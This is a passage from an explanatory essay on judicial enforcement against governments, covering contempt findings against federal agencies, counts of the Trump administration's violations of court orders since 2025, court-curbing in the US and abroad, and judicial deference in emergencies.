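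Voters may be the least reliable of these people. Schauer (2007) argues in *Ambivalence About the Law* that the public rarely punishes officials who break the law for ends it considers good. Lincoln was re-elected in 1864, and Faubus was re-elected in 1958 by voters who thought segregation was a good end. Officials and members of Congress can act much sooner than voters, and the lawyers among them have usually learned that a final judgment binds the president. *Rule of Law* quotes law professors Saikrishna Prakash and John Yoo as saying that the other branches "must obey and enforce such judgments". Yoo is well known for defending broad presidential power, so his agreement shows how widely lawyers have accepted the duty.

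Some conservative lawyers now want to narrow the president's duty to follow the courts. Reason's *Can the President Lawfully Ignore a Supreme Court Decision?* describes two of them, Michael Paulsen and Ed Whelan, who defend a form of departmentalism. A president could adopt their view of precedent and still obey every judgment. But if government lawyers came to think that judgments were optional too, a future president would find it easier to continue a policy after a court ruled against it without losing those lawyers.

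## What can judges do about disobedience, and has it worked since 2025?

A judge who suspects an agency of breaking an order can set tighter deadlines, demand progress reports or summon officials to explain themselves. If the agency ignores those demands too, the last resort is to hold it in contempt. For decades, American judges who found federal agencies in contempt almost never punished them, but the agencies usually complied eventually.

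### Findings without punishment

Scholars knew little about contempt findings against federal agencies until Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, searched trial court records. The Supreme Court had issued no opinion on contempt sanctions against agencies, and appeals courts tended to decide such cases on narrow grounds. Parrillo and his research team searched a database of judicial opinions and, from more than 12,000 results, found about 650 opinions that seriously considered holding an agency in contempt. They also searched docket sheets, the running lists of everything filed in a case, from about 1990 onwards. There they found some 1,400 suits, or about one a week, in which someone had asked for a contempt finding or a judge had begun proceedings. Judges had made a finding in about 80 suits, including some that higher courts later overturned.

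Most requests for contempt therefore fail, but they often start a negotiation. *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders* (Parrillo, 2019) describes how an agency says it needs more time because it lacks money, staff or scientific evidence. The judge cannot easily tell whether this is true, and usually compromises. One judge spent six years getting the health department to send Medicare patients clearer notices when it denied them benefits. Ordering a senior official to testify can speed up compliance, since it forces the head of the agency to pay attention. But appeals courts sometimes block such orders, as the Federal Circuit did when Judge Eaton summoned the head of Customs over tariff refunds.

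Judges punished disobedience much less often than they found it. They tried to fine federal agencies 13 times, and higher courts or other judicial bodies blocked ten of the fines, sometimes with only hours to spare. One of the ten would have cost the Army Corps of Engineers $500,000 a day, about 4 percent of its budget. The other three were tiny, and nobody appealed them. Other defendants don't get this protection. For example, Pennsylvania's welfare department paid more than $1.2 million after an appeals court upheld daily fines against it in 1982.

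Parrillo found only four cases in which a judge jailed a federal official or credibly threatened to. In 1955 a judge had the Securities and Exchange Commission's top lawyer taken into custody for withholding files. An appeals judge halted the imprisonment within hours, and the appeals court later removed the trial judge from the underlying case for bias. In 2001 a trade court judge locked up two Commerce Department lawyers for about four hours for refusing to name the officials behind an appeal. Higher courts stopped the contempt proceedings, and the judge eventually withdrew from the case, complaining bitterly about the higher courts.

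### Two days from jail

The most senior official to come close to jail was Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary who took over the steel mills for Truman in 1952. A year earlier, he was in a dispute with the Dollar family over the ownership of a shipping company, Dollar Steamship Lines. The company was deep in debt to the government during the Depression, and the family handed over its shares in return for release from the debt. The war made the company rich again, and it repaid what it owed. The family then sued to get the shares back, arguing that they had only been collateral.

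In 1950 the appeals court in Washington agreed with the family, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. Truman told Sawyer to take all appropriate action to protect the government's claim. When a judge ordered Sawyer to give the family "effective possession" of the shares, he delivered the certificates without signing them over. His officials persuaded the company's managers not to register the transfer, then voted the shares against the family at the next shareholders' meeting. Meanwhile, the Justice Department filed a new lawsuit in San Francisco in the name of the United States and won an injunction forbidding the transfer that the Washington court had ordered.

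The appeals court held Sawyer and several other officials in contempt in May 1951 and gave them five days to comply or go to jail. With two days left, Chief Justice Fred Vinson suspended the punishment. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider the government's petitions and left the suspension in place. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, warned that the Court was protecting official disobedience and wrote that the Court itself was now "on trial". The family settled in June 1952 for half the value of the shares it had won. Parrillo suggests the family may have doubted whether the courts would ever enforce the judgment.

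*Land v. Dollar*, a shipping dispute, makes Truman's prompt return of the steel mills look less like a fixed habit of obedience. His administration resisted the Dollars for more than a year and settled with them in the same month that it gave up the mills. The steel ruling was famous and came from the Supreme Court, whereas the shipping dispute was obscure and the government could keep inventing reasons why the order did not quite apply.

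The Supreme Court never said whether judges could jail a cabinet secretary. Parrillo thinks higher courts prefer to leave such questions open, because officials may fear even a small chance of jail. If courts openly admitted that judges would never punish an agency, they would also undermine the idea that the government is subject to the same law as everyone else.

### Why officials feared a bare finding

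Agencies nevertheless worked hard to avoid contempt findings. Two environmental policy institutes reported that senior managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally", although the threat was not real. Parrillo attributes this to shame. Federal officials spend their careers among people who believe court orders must be obeyed, and a contempt finding shows those people that an official has broken that rule. Agencies also depend on Justice Department lawyers, who have their own reputations with judges to protect. In 1978 a judge who was about to hold Attorney General Griffin Bell in contempt said the finding alone would be a severe sanction for the country's chief law enforcement officer.

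The evidence that shame makes officials comply is only suggestive. It consists largely of officials' statements and of agencies that complied soon after a threat, some of which may have been about to comply anyway. In 2008 a Montana judge raised the possibility of jailing the official in charge of the Forest Service, which had missed several deadlines for studying the effects of its fire retardants. The service finished the study before the hearing, but its staff testified that internal confusion explained both the delay and the eventual result. Shame has also failed in some cases. A judge held Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt in contempt in 1999 over the mismanagement of Native American trust accounts, then held his successor, Gale Norton, in contempt in 2002 in the same lawsuit. An appeals court overturned the finding against Norton.

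Parrillo argues that shame depends on people believing that official disobedience is rare, so judges who announce more violations, or punish them spectacularly, could weaken the norm they are trying to enforce. Shame also depends on officials caring about the opinion of people who hold the norm. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, accepted a contempt finding in 1984 because he thought the science did not support the rule a judge had ordered him to issue. Parrillo warned in January 2018 that partisanship might weaken shame on a larger scale, if members of one party stopped seeing any shame in a finding against one of their own.

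### Counting violations since January 2025

Four organisations have tried to count how often the second Trump administration has disobeyed judges. The Washington Post published an early count in July 2025. The Associated Press reviewed hundreds of pages of court records for *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026). The legal publication Just Security has updated its list, *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), several times. Lawfare, also a legal publication, tracks violations in immigrants' habeas corpus cases, and *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) gives its latest total.

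| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | To July 2025 | Lawsuits with a ruling against the administration in which it faced accusations of defiance | 57 of 165 |
| Thanawala | First 15 months | Lawsuits, mostly over policy, in which a judge found a violation | 31, about one in eight of those with a blocked action |
| Thanawala | Published May 2026 | Lapses in individual immigration cases | More than 250 |
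| Just Security | To March 2026 | Cases in which judges raised concerns about non-compliance, leaving out the wave of habeas petitions | 34 |
| Just Security | To June 2026 | Habeas cases with non-compliance | At least 740 |
| Pompilio | To December 2026 | Habeas cases in which a judge found a broken order | 1,444 |

The Post's share, 35 percent, is much higher than the Associated Press's one in eight, mainly because the Post counted accusations, which plaintiffs have an incentive to make. Just Security counts only cases in which a judge expressed concern, but some are far from open defiance. Its cases range from the deportation flights to public comments by Justice Department staff about a murder defendant, which a judge thought had broken a court rule.

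The immigration totals are larger because there are so many cases. *Tracking the Rise of Immigration-Related Habeas Corpus Cases* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counts 100,793 petitions between January 2025 and the start of December 2026. Lawfare's 1,444 cases are about 1.4 percent of these. That is a minimum, because the count includes only violations that a judge noticed and recorded, and some petitions never led to an order the government could break. The tracker counts each case once, however many orders the government broke in it (Pompilio, *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*). It includes both trivial failures, such as a missed filing, and serious ones, such as holding someone after a judge ordered their release.

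Better searching also explains part of the increase. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) presented the first list in April, and Pompilio added at least 56 cases four days later. Lawfare's staff use an AI model, Claude, to write programs that search court dockets for likely violations, then check each case themselves. Judges have also compiled lists. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, did so for his district, and a judge in New Jersey ordered the government to report its own violations.

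Legal scholars and former judges told Thanawala that they could recall at most a few violations during the whole term of any other recent president. They were probably forgetting some, because Parrillo's research turned up contempt findings that almost nobody had heard of. No one has calculated the share of orders that earlier administrations violated, and the current one has faced more than 700 lawsuits, so it has had more orders to violate. Still, judges found violations in 31 lawsuits within 15 months, which is hard to explain by the number of lawsuits alone. Parrillo found about 80 contempt findings over many decades, but the two figures are not directly comparable because judges can find a violation without holding anyone in contempt.

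### The deportation flights

On 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, temporarily barred the administration from deporting groups of Venezuelans under a 1798 wartime law. He told the government's lawyers to have any planes turned around. Two planes carrying men protected by the order went on to El Salvador, where the authorities imprisoned the men for four months. News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) puts the number of men at more than 100.

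The administration has never said that it defied Boasberg. Its lawyers argued that his written order, issued after the hearing, did not repeat the instruction to turn the planes around, and that the men had already left the country by then. Boasberg concluded that officials had willfully disobeyed him and pointed to their "gleeful" boasts afterwards, as Just Security records.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court lifted Judge Boasberg's order by 5–4, ruling that the men should have filed habeas petitions where the government was holding them. Boasberg still found probable cause to charge someone with criminal contempt, reasoning that officials had to obey the order while it was in force. The government could avoid charges by correcting its violation. Otherwise, he planned to identify the people whose "specific act or omission" had caused it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's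 *ICE slow walks and fails to comply with court orders*. If the Justice Department would not prosecute them, he would appoint a private lawyer to do so.

He had not reached that stage by autumn 2026. Appeals judges threw out his finding in August 2025, and the full appeals court allowed him to resume that November. In April 2026 a divided three-judge panel told him to end the investigation, calling it "intrusive". In *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, Lederman (2026) accuses senior Justice Department officials of plotting to disable judicial review, and the panel of effectively condoning the plot.

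The full court reheard the case on 29 September. Litman (2026), who had signed a brief supporting Judge Boasberg, wrote in *Crucial Hearing on Team Trump's Contempt for the Rule of Law* that the court faced a narrow question about whether Boasberg could keep asking if officials had knowingly defied him. Brett Shumate, for the Justice Department, argued that only a prosecutor may investigate a crime. The administration has said that Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, was responsible for the transfer, and Shumate said that Boasberg should refer her for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. The referral would go to the Justice Department, which maintains that nobody broke the order.

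Several judges were sceptical. Patricia Millett asked why Boasberg should not find out whether other officials were involved. Cornelia Pillard said the case was about whether courts "are at the mercy of the executive", according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). Most of the judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue, but the court was still considering its decision on 5 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Boasberg's Trump Contempt Probe Returns* (2026).

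The dispute has so far followed the pattern Parrillo found. A trial judge moved towards punishment, and appeals judges repeatedly stopped the process without ruling that officials are immune. The delay also favours the government, as it did in *Land v. Dollar*. The men have left the prison, so a conviction could deter future violations but would not undo this one. In a separate appeal, the administration is fighting an order to help some of the deported Venezuelans return, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans*.

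### Kilmar Abrego Garcia

Officials also deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in March 2025, although an immigration judge had forbidden it. In 2019 the judge had found a "clear probability" that he would face persecution there, according to Balls & Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026). The government admitted its mistake in court but did not bring him back.

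Paula Xinis, a federal judge in Maryland, ordered the administration to "facilitate and effectuate" his return. In April 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the duty to facilitate it, with no justice publicly dissenting. But the Court asked Xinis to clarify what she meant by "effectuate", because judges should respect the president's control of foreign affairs. The administration used that uncertainty to argue that facilitating his return meant only removing obstacles on the American side, such as letting him in if he turned up at the border. Staton and Vanberg would expect a government to exploit a vague order in this way.

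Xinis responded by demanding reports and evidence about what officials had done. She received evasive answers, and criticised the government's "willful and bad faith refusal" to hand over information. An appeals court warned that the executive and the judiciary had to respect each other. Xinis left open the possibility of contempt while she gathered evidence. In June 2025 the administration brought Abrego Garcia back and immediately charged him with smuggling migrants, which he denied. Disputes followed over detaining him and deporting him to another country, and in one of them Xinis again said that officials had defied her.

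The administration eventually brought Kilmar Abrego Garcia back, which was the main thing the courts had ordered. This is some evidence that judicial pressure works. But it took about two months, during which he remained in a foreign prison, and the criminal charges against him let officials present his return as their own decision. It is also hard to know how much the judges contributed, because the case had attracted enormous publicity and few of the other deported men came back.

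### "Complying, appealing and winning"

The administration's supporters say the judges are often the ones breaking the law. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". Higher courts sided at least partly with the administration in 15 of the 31 lawsuits. In March 2026, for example, an appeals court blocked Judge Sunshine Sykes's order requiring bond hearings for immigrants nationwide, finding that she had probably exceeded her authority. Democratic presidents appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents appointed 7. That imbalance may reflect bias, but plaintiffs also try to sue where they expect sympathetic judges.

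Those victories show that trial judges have sometimes gone too far, but not that officials complied. In some of the 15 cases, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, while in others it only limited what the trial judge could do about the violation. A party that thinks an order is wrong must also normally obey it until a court suspends or overturns it. The government relied on that principle in 1947, when it asked the Supreme Court to uphold contempt penalties against the United Mine Workers for striking in breach of a court order. The Court agreed, although there was reasonable doubt about whether the order was valid.

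A White House spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, told Thanawala that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings". That promise means little if the administration decides for itself which rulings are lawful. But officials have a good explanation in some of the smaller cases, because immigration petitions have overwhelmed government lawyers and a missed filing may be the result of overwork. Civil contempt does not require intent to disobey, and many of the violations in Lawfare's list may not be defiance.

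The Supreme Court has also made it easier for the government to keep an unlawful policy in place without disobeying a court. In *Trump v. CASA*, on 27 June 2025, it ruled 6–3 that trial judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but may not protect other people just because the policy is likely to be illegal for them too. The Court left class actions available and did not decide whether judges can set aside an agency's rules for everyone.

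There were reasonable arguments for this limit. Under the old practice, one judge could block a policy nationwide even if the government had won in several other courts, and the policy's opponents could look for the friendliest court. But the ruling means that many more people must sue to get protection, and judges must enforce many more separate orders. Officials who apply a policy to someone who has not sued break no order, so counts of violations will not include that person.

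Critics think the justices have encouraged disobedience more directly. In June 2025 the Court let the administration resume deporting people to countries other than their own, although the trial judge in the case had found that officials had violated his order. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused her colleagues of rewarding non-compliance. The officials got the policy they wanted, so they had little reason to regret breaking the order.

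### When leaders feel no shame

Shame works best on officials who expect their colleagues to disapprove. Since 2025, senior politicians have often given officials reason to expect approval instead, and one whom Judge Boasberg holds in contempt may now gain admirers in the president's party. Vice President JD Vance has suggested that the president could ignore court orders. Trump called for Boasberg's impeachment, which drew a rare public rebuke from Chief Justice Roberts, and the Justice Department filed a misconduct complaint against Boasberg.

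The department's lawyers are under pressure too. Erez Reuveni, who represented the government in the Abrego Garcia case, told Xinis that the deportation had been a mistake. The department put him on leave and then fired him. Parrillo and Grove expected restraint from government lawyers, but that restraint weakens when lawyers can lose their jobs for being honest with a judge.

Even so, officials have not openly rejected the duty to obey. Shumate told the appeals court that the department always advises its clients to comply with orders, and called compliance "the right thing to do". Its lawyers usually argue about what an order means. In October 2025, for instance, Judge William Smith found that the Department of Homeland Security was evading his order not to make states help with immigration enforcement in return for disaster relief money. Homeland Security had kept the condition on some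 grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned him. Smith called this "ham-handed". Officials would not need such excuses if nobody minded defiance. They also eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits Thanawala reviewed.

A contempt finding on 25 September 2026 shows that judges can still put a lot of pressure on the government, though it may achieve little. Judge Stephanie Gallagher, a first-term Trump appointee, oversees a settlement protecting people who came to the United States as unaccompanied children and sought asylum. The government had wrongly deported about 100 of them. It deported one young Salvadoran, known in court as E.L.A., in March 2026, brought him back, and deported him again in August. Gallagher ruled that the government had violated three of her orders, according to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Finds Trump Admin in Contempt for Wrongful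 Deportation*.

Gallagher ordered the government to return him and not to deport him again until it had decided his asylum claim. She imposed no punishment, though his lawyers had not yet asked for any. The administration had already admitted its mistake and offered to bring him back, so it still accepted that the order bound it. But she had also found the administration in contempt in July, over another part of the same case, and that did not make officials careful enough to avoid deporting him a second time. Because Trump appointed her, her rulings are harder to blame on partisanship, and such rulings are one of the few ways a judge might still embarrass this administration.

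Judges can also stop believing the government, a response that doesn't depend on embarrassment or on marshals. Courts traditionally presume that officials have acted properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. This presumption of regularity can spare an agency from handing over documents or end a lawsuit early. Just Security lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which courts distrusted the government's information or statements. At a hearing in July 2025, Xinis told the government's lawyers that they had "destroyed" the presumption in her view, and a magistrate judge in Washington wrote that "trust, but verify is in". Hutzler's *'Furious' judges are tired of assuming Trump administration's good faith* described the same change in October 2026.

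Losing the presumption puts the government at a disadvantage in every case, including those it deserves to win. The loss should matter most to the lawyers who appear before the same judges every week, and much less to politicians. Higher courts can also keep trusting the government after trial judges have stopped.

Some commentators want trial judges to go further. Balls & Strikes, a site run by a group that campaigns for court reform, argues that judges already have the tools to deal with non-compliance and should use them. Parrillo's work suggests that punishing officials publicises their disobedience and makes it seem more normal. That was a good reason for restraint when violations were rare and obscure, but it is much weaker now that Lawfare has published a list of more than a thousand and officials have boasted about one of them. The remaining risk is that a higher court blocks a punishment,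 or the marshals refuse to carry it out, which would show officials that they had even less to fear.

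## Do courts retreat when politicians threaten them?

Judges who confront a government also have to think about what politicians can do to them in return. Political scientists call such retaliation court-curbing. Jefferson's allies tried several kinds around the time of *Marbury*, when they abolished judgeships, cancelled the Supreme Court's sittings and impeached two judges. Epstein and Knight (2018) list many others in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*. The main ones work like this:

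- Changing the number of judges. A government can add seats and fill them with allies, as Egypt's rulers did with their constitutional court. In 1866 Congress cut the size of the Supreme Court so that President Andrew Johnson could not fill vacancies.
- Forcing judges out, by impeaching them, lowering the retirement age or ending their terms early. Boris Yeltsin suspended Russia's whole Constitutional Court in 1993, and it did not resume work for nearly two years.
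- Cutting jurisdiction. The judges keep their jobs but lose the cases that politicians worry about. Pakistan moved constitutional cases to a new court by amending its constitution in 2025.
- Cutting money. In 2015 Kansas legislators voted to cut off the state courts' budget if judges struck down a law reducing the state supreme court's control over lower courts. The judges struck it down anyway, and the legislators backed off.
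- Changing how judges get or keep their posts. After the Supreme Court's 2015 rulings on same-sex marriage and health insurance, Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting voters remove justices, as Hager and Uribe-McGuire (2024) recount in *Judicial Guardians*.
- Requiring a larger majority of judges to strike down a law.

Politicians who attack a court also lose its help in later cases. Whittington therefore expects legislators to attack only when the harm they suffer from rulings they dislike (D) is greater than the value of the court's other work to them (U) plus the political damage they would suffer for attacking it (C), or D > U + C. If D is 5 and U is 3, they leave the court alone when C is 4 but attack when C falls to 1.

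### A case that Congress took away

After the Civil War, the US Army governed Mississippi under laws passed by a Republican Congress. In 1867 it arrested William McCardle, a newspaper editor who had attacked military rule in print, and held him for trial by a military commission. He sought habeas corpus, lost, and appealed to the Supreme Court. Republicans feared that the justices would use his case to declare military government in the South unconstitutional. The House passed a bill requiring two-thirds of the justices to agree before the Court could strike down a federal law, but the Senate never passed it.

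The Supreme Court heard McCardle's appeal in March 1868. Before it ruled, Congress repealed the law that had allowed him to appeal, overriding President Johnson's veto. The justices could have decided the case while the repeal was still pending, but they waited. Justice Robert Grier protested that they were avoiding their duty. In 1869 the Court unanimously dismissed *Ex parte McCardle* for lack of jurisdiction and said it could not inquire into Congress's motives.

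The dismissal was defensible, since the Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the Court's power to hear appeals. The delay is better evidence of a retreat, but the retreat was limited. The Court noted in its opinion that prisoners could still reach it by another route, and later in 1869 it agreed to hear a similar case that came that way.

### Bills that never pass

Congress changed the law in McCardle's case, but most court-curbing bills never even get a committee hearing, so it is less obvious why judges would care about them.

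Rosenberg (1992), in *Judicial Independence and the Reality of Political Power*, examined nine periods of intense congressional hostility to the Supreme Court and found that the Court stayed independent in only three. In the other six it avoided certain cases, moved closer to what Congress wanted or reversed itself. In 1957, for example, the Court limited legislators' power to question suspected communists, and members of Congress tried to cut its jurisdiction. Two years later the Court upheld similar questioning. Over the same period, rulings in favor of federal and state governments rose by 14 percent from their low point, although Rosenberg warns that this is weak evidence because the cases covered so many subjects. His nine periods also provide little evidence about calmer years.

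*The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (Clark 2009) compares the number of bills to limit judicial power introduced in Congress each year from 1877 to 2006 with the number of federal laws the Supreme Court struck down the next year. The Court tended to strike down fewer laws after years with more bills. It struck down 284 in all, and Clark's model predicts that it would have struck down another 143 if there had been no such bills. He estimates that going from no bills to ten in a year roughly halves the number of laws struck down the next year. Going from ten to 25 makes almost no further difference, but that is largely because his formula for converting bills into a measure of hostility levels off at about ten.

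Clark argues that the justices read hostile bills as a sign that the public is losing confidence in them. He does not think they expect the bills to pass. He interviewed three justices and ten former law clerks. One justice said of Congress, and especially the House, "They really have their finger on the pulse of the public."

Congress can send this signal as a bluff. In Clark's model, the Court gains as much from a bold ruling that the public accepts as it loses from one that the public rejects, so it holds back when it thinks rejection is more likely than not. Members of Congress want the Court to hold back, but they lose votes by attacking a popular court. If votes matter more to them than policy, they attack only an unpopular court, so the justices can treat an attack as evidence that the Court is unpopular.

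If policy matters more, the result depends on p, the probability that the Court is unpopular. When p is above one half, Congress always attacks and the Court always gives way, even though it knows Congress may be bluffing. When p is lower, Congress can attack a popular Court only with probability p/(1 − p), because the justices would ignore more frequent attacks. Suppose p is 0.2. Out of 100 situations, Congress attacks in all 20 where the Court is unpopular and in 20 of the 80 where it is popular. The Court is then unpopular in half of the situations where Congress attacks, which is just enough for it to take an attack seriously.

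The model implies that justices should pay more attention to attacks from their allies, who have less reason to bluff. Clark reports that bills had a significant effect when the Court and Congress were politically aligned and no significant effect when they were opposed. But this does not establish that the two effects differ. His regression's estimate of the difference is very imprecise and has the opposite sign from the one he predicted, so this result is less well supported than his main one.

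Later studies partly support the main result. Mark and Zilis (2019) found in *When the Supreme Court is under siege from Congress* that chief justices were nearly 30 percent less likely to vote against Congress when court-curbing was at its peak. Hager and Uribe-McGuire studied individual federal cases up to 2008 and found that when a lower court had struck down a federal law, the Supreme Court was more likely to uphold that law after a year with many court-curbing bills. They found no such change when the lower court had upheld the law, so the justices seem to have been correcting other judges as well as restraining themselves.

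Other scholars doubt that the bills matter much. Segal, Westerland and Lindquist (2011), in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review*, found that the Court struck down fewer laws when it was ideologically distant from Congress. But Hager and Uribe-McGuire note that the study found no consistent effect from the bills. Catalano (2025) objects that nearly all this research treats every bill as equally serious, so a gesture by one angry member counts as much as a plan with the leadership's support.

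The justices' own views may also be changing. *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court* describes the view that the events that move public opinion move judges too. A wave of conservative feeling, for instance, could produce hostile bills in Congress and also make some justices less willing to strike down conservative laws. Clark's analysis accounts for changes in who sat on the Court, but not for changes in the views of sitting justices. The bills probably have some effect, but the estimate of 143 missing rulings reflects a correlation with hostility, and fear may explain only part of them.

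### The switch in 1937

People who think threats change rulings often cite Justice Owen Roberts. In 1935 and 1936 the Supreme Court struck down important parts of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide in November 1936. On 5 February 1937 he asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices, one for each who stayed on past 70. On 29 March Roberts made what became known as "the switch in time that saved nine". He joined the 5–4 majority in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* that upheld a minimum wage for women, ten months after voting to strike down a similar law from New York.

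Roberts could not have been reacting to the plan when he voted in *Parrish*. *Mr. Justice Roberts* (Frankfurter, 1955) includes a memorandum that Roberts gave Frankfurter after leaving the Court. According to the memorandum, the justices split 4–4 on 19 December 1936, with Roberts in favour of the minimum wage. They expected Justice Harlan Stone's support, but he was seriously ill, so they waited until he returned and cast the fifth vote in February. *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (Ho and Quinn, 2010) reports that virtually all historians accept that the Court decided the case before Roosevelt revealed his plan. Ho and Quinn add that the justices then held back the opinion to avoid looking as though they had caved in.

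Roberts said he had voted against New York only because its lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule the 1923 precedent that stood in their way. This explanation was convenient and written years later, but Frankfurter found some support for it in the Court's records. In November 1936 the justices split 4–4 over New York's unemployment insurance law, which left it in force, and Frankfurter worked out that Roberts must have voted to uphold it.

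Roberts may still have been responding to the election. Ho and Quinn analysed 334 divided decisions from 1932 to 1941 and found that he moved sharply to the left in the term that began in October 1936, most likely soon after Roosevelt's victory. Their method cannot show why he moved. Roberts also wrote in his memorandum that he surprised his colleagues by voting to hear *Parrish* in October, before the election.

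Roosevelt's threat could still have influenced Roberts's votes after December. In April and May 1937, Roberts supplied the fifth vote to uphold federal protection for trade unions and a federal unemployment insurance tax. The Court heard both cases after Roosevelt had announced his plan.

The plan itself failed. A month after the announcement, 53 percent of Americans opposed it and 47 percent supported it, according to Gallup's *A Supreme Court Power Play*. In *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court*, Caldeira analyzed 18 Gallup polls from that spring and found that the justices' own actions affected public support for the Court. The new rulings made the plan seem unnecessary. Congress had also guaranteed justices full pay in retirement, and in May one of the conservatives, Willis Van Devanter, said he would retire. The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the bill "applies force to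 the judiciary". In July the Senate, where Roosevelt's fellow Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats, defeated the bill by voting 70–20 to send it back to committee.

Roosevelt got the Court he wanted by waiting for seats to open. Vladeck points out in *The Switch in Time That Saved Nine* that he had appointed eight of the nine justices by July 1941. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's lasting change almost entirely to these appointments. Roberts had almost no lasting effect on the Court and was soon its most conservative member.

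### Four governments that went ahead

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, faced far less resistance in Hungary. In 2010 it won 53 percent of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution on its own. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how Fidesz changed the Constitutional Court's membership and jurisdiction after losing cases there. The party took sole control of nominations, raised the number of judges from 11 to 15, and barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200. The Constitutional Court and the European Union's Court of Justice both ruled against the lower retirement age in 2012, but many of the judges never got their old posts back.

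Poland's Law and Justice party won only a simple majority in 2015, so it could not amend the constitution. Instead, President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in judges whom the previous parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in the new majority's choices. When the tribunal ruled against the government in March 2016, the prime minister refused to publish the judgment. By the end of that year, the party's appointees were in charge of the tribunal. In 2018 the party tried to retire about a third of the Supreme Court early. This time the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop, and parliament reinstated the judges within weeks.

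In Israel, Benjamin Netanyahu's government announced a plan in January 2023 to take control of judicial appointments and let parliament override the Supreme Court. Huge crowds protested every week, and thousands of military reservists threatened to stop volunteering for duty. Netanyahu suspended the plan in March after a general strike. In July parliament passed one part of it, a law that stopped judges from overturning government decisions for being unreasonable. The Supreme Court struck down the law 8–7 on 1 January 2024, and the government, by then at war in Gaza, did not defy the ruling. In March 2025 parliament passed a milder change to appointments, which ended the justices' power to block candidates for their own court and was to take effect after the next election, due by October 2026.

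In September 2024 Mexico's ruling party, Morena, and its allies amended the constitution to replace all of the country's judges with elected ones. They were one vote short in the Senate until an opposition senator joined them. A judge ordered President Claudia Sheinbaum to withdraw the published amendment, and she refused. In November seven of the eleven Supreme Court justices were ready to strike down part of the amendment, but they needed eight. About 13 percent of voters turned out for the first elections in June 2025. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on lists that party supporters handed out to tell people how to vote. The reform left the remaining federal judgeships for an election in 2027.

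Whittington's C, which is how much a government loses by attacking a court, helps explain these results. Israeli reservists and strikers could hurt the government immediately, but Polish protesters could not. Poland's government gave way over the Supreme Court only when the EU intervened. Fidesz in Hungary and Morena in Mexico had enough seats to ignore the opposition, and many Mexicans liked the idea of electing judges. Driscoll and Nelson found some evidence that Americans punish politicians who attack courts, but mainly when they do not know the politician's party.

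Retreating would probably not have saved the Hungarian, Polish or Mexican judges. A court can protect itself by giving way if politicians want different rulings, as Republicans did in 1868, but giving way does little to help if they want different judges.

These attacks are also hard to undo. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 promising to restore the courts, but it could not override a presidential veto. President Duda blocked its main reforms, and Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice also backed, succeeded him in August 2025. By then more than 2,500 judges owed their appointments or promotions to the council that politicians had taken over. Removing all of them would cast doubt on their past rulings and look like another purge. Tusk's government has also declined to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings because it says the tribunal is no longer a lawful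 court. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026 and won its own two-thirds majority. Unlike Tusk's coalition, it can change the constitution, but rebuilding the courts without other parties' support would give the next governing party a reason to remake them too.

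## Why do courts defer on war, security and emergencies?

Judges also defer to the government when nobody is threatening them, especially when it says the country is in danger. To defer is to accept the government's judgment in place of their own. The three common explanations for judicial deference in wartime predict different behaviour.

The simplest explanation is that the executive knows more. It has spies, soldiers and classified reports, while judges have only what the lawyers show them. If this is the reason, judges should defer on facts and forecasts, such as whether a suspect is dangerous, but not on what a statute means. They should also defer less once they can see the evidence.

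Judges may instead defer because they fear that a mistake would be catastrophic. Suppose a judge thinks a detention programme has a 5 percent chance of preventing an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the programme does 20 units of harm to the people detained. The expected benefit is 50 units, so the judge upholds the programme even though it will probably achieve nothing. At 1 percent the expected benefit is 10 units, and the judge should strike it down. Judges who reason this way should defer most at the height of the danger, even on points of law, but they usually get their estimate of the risk from the government.

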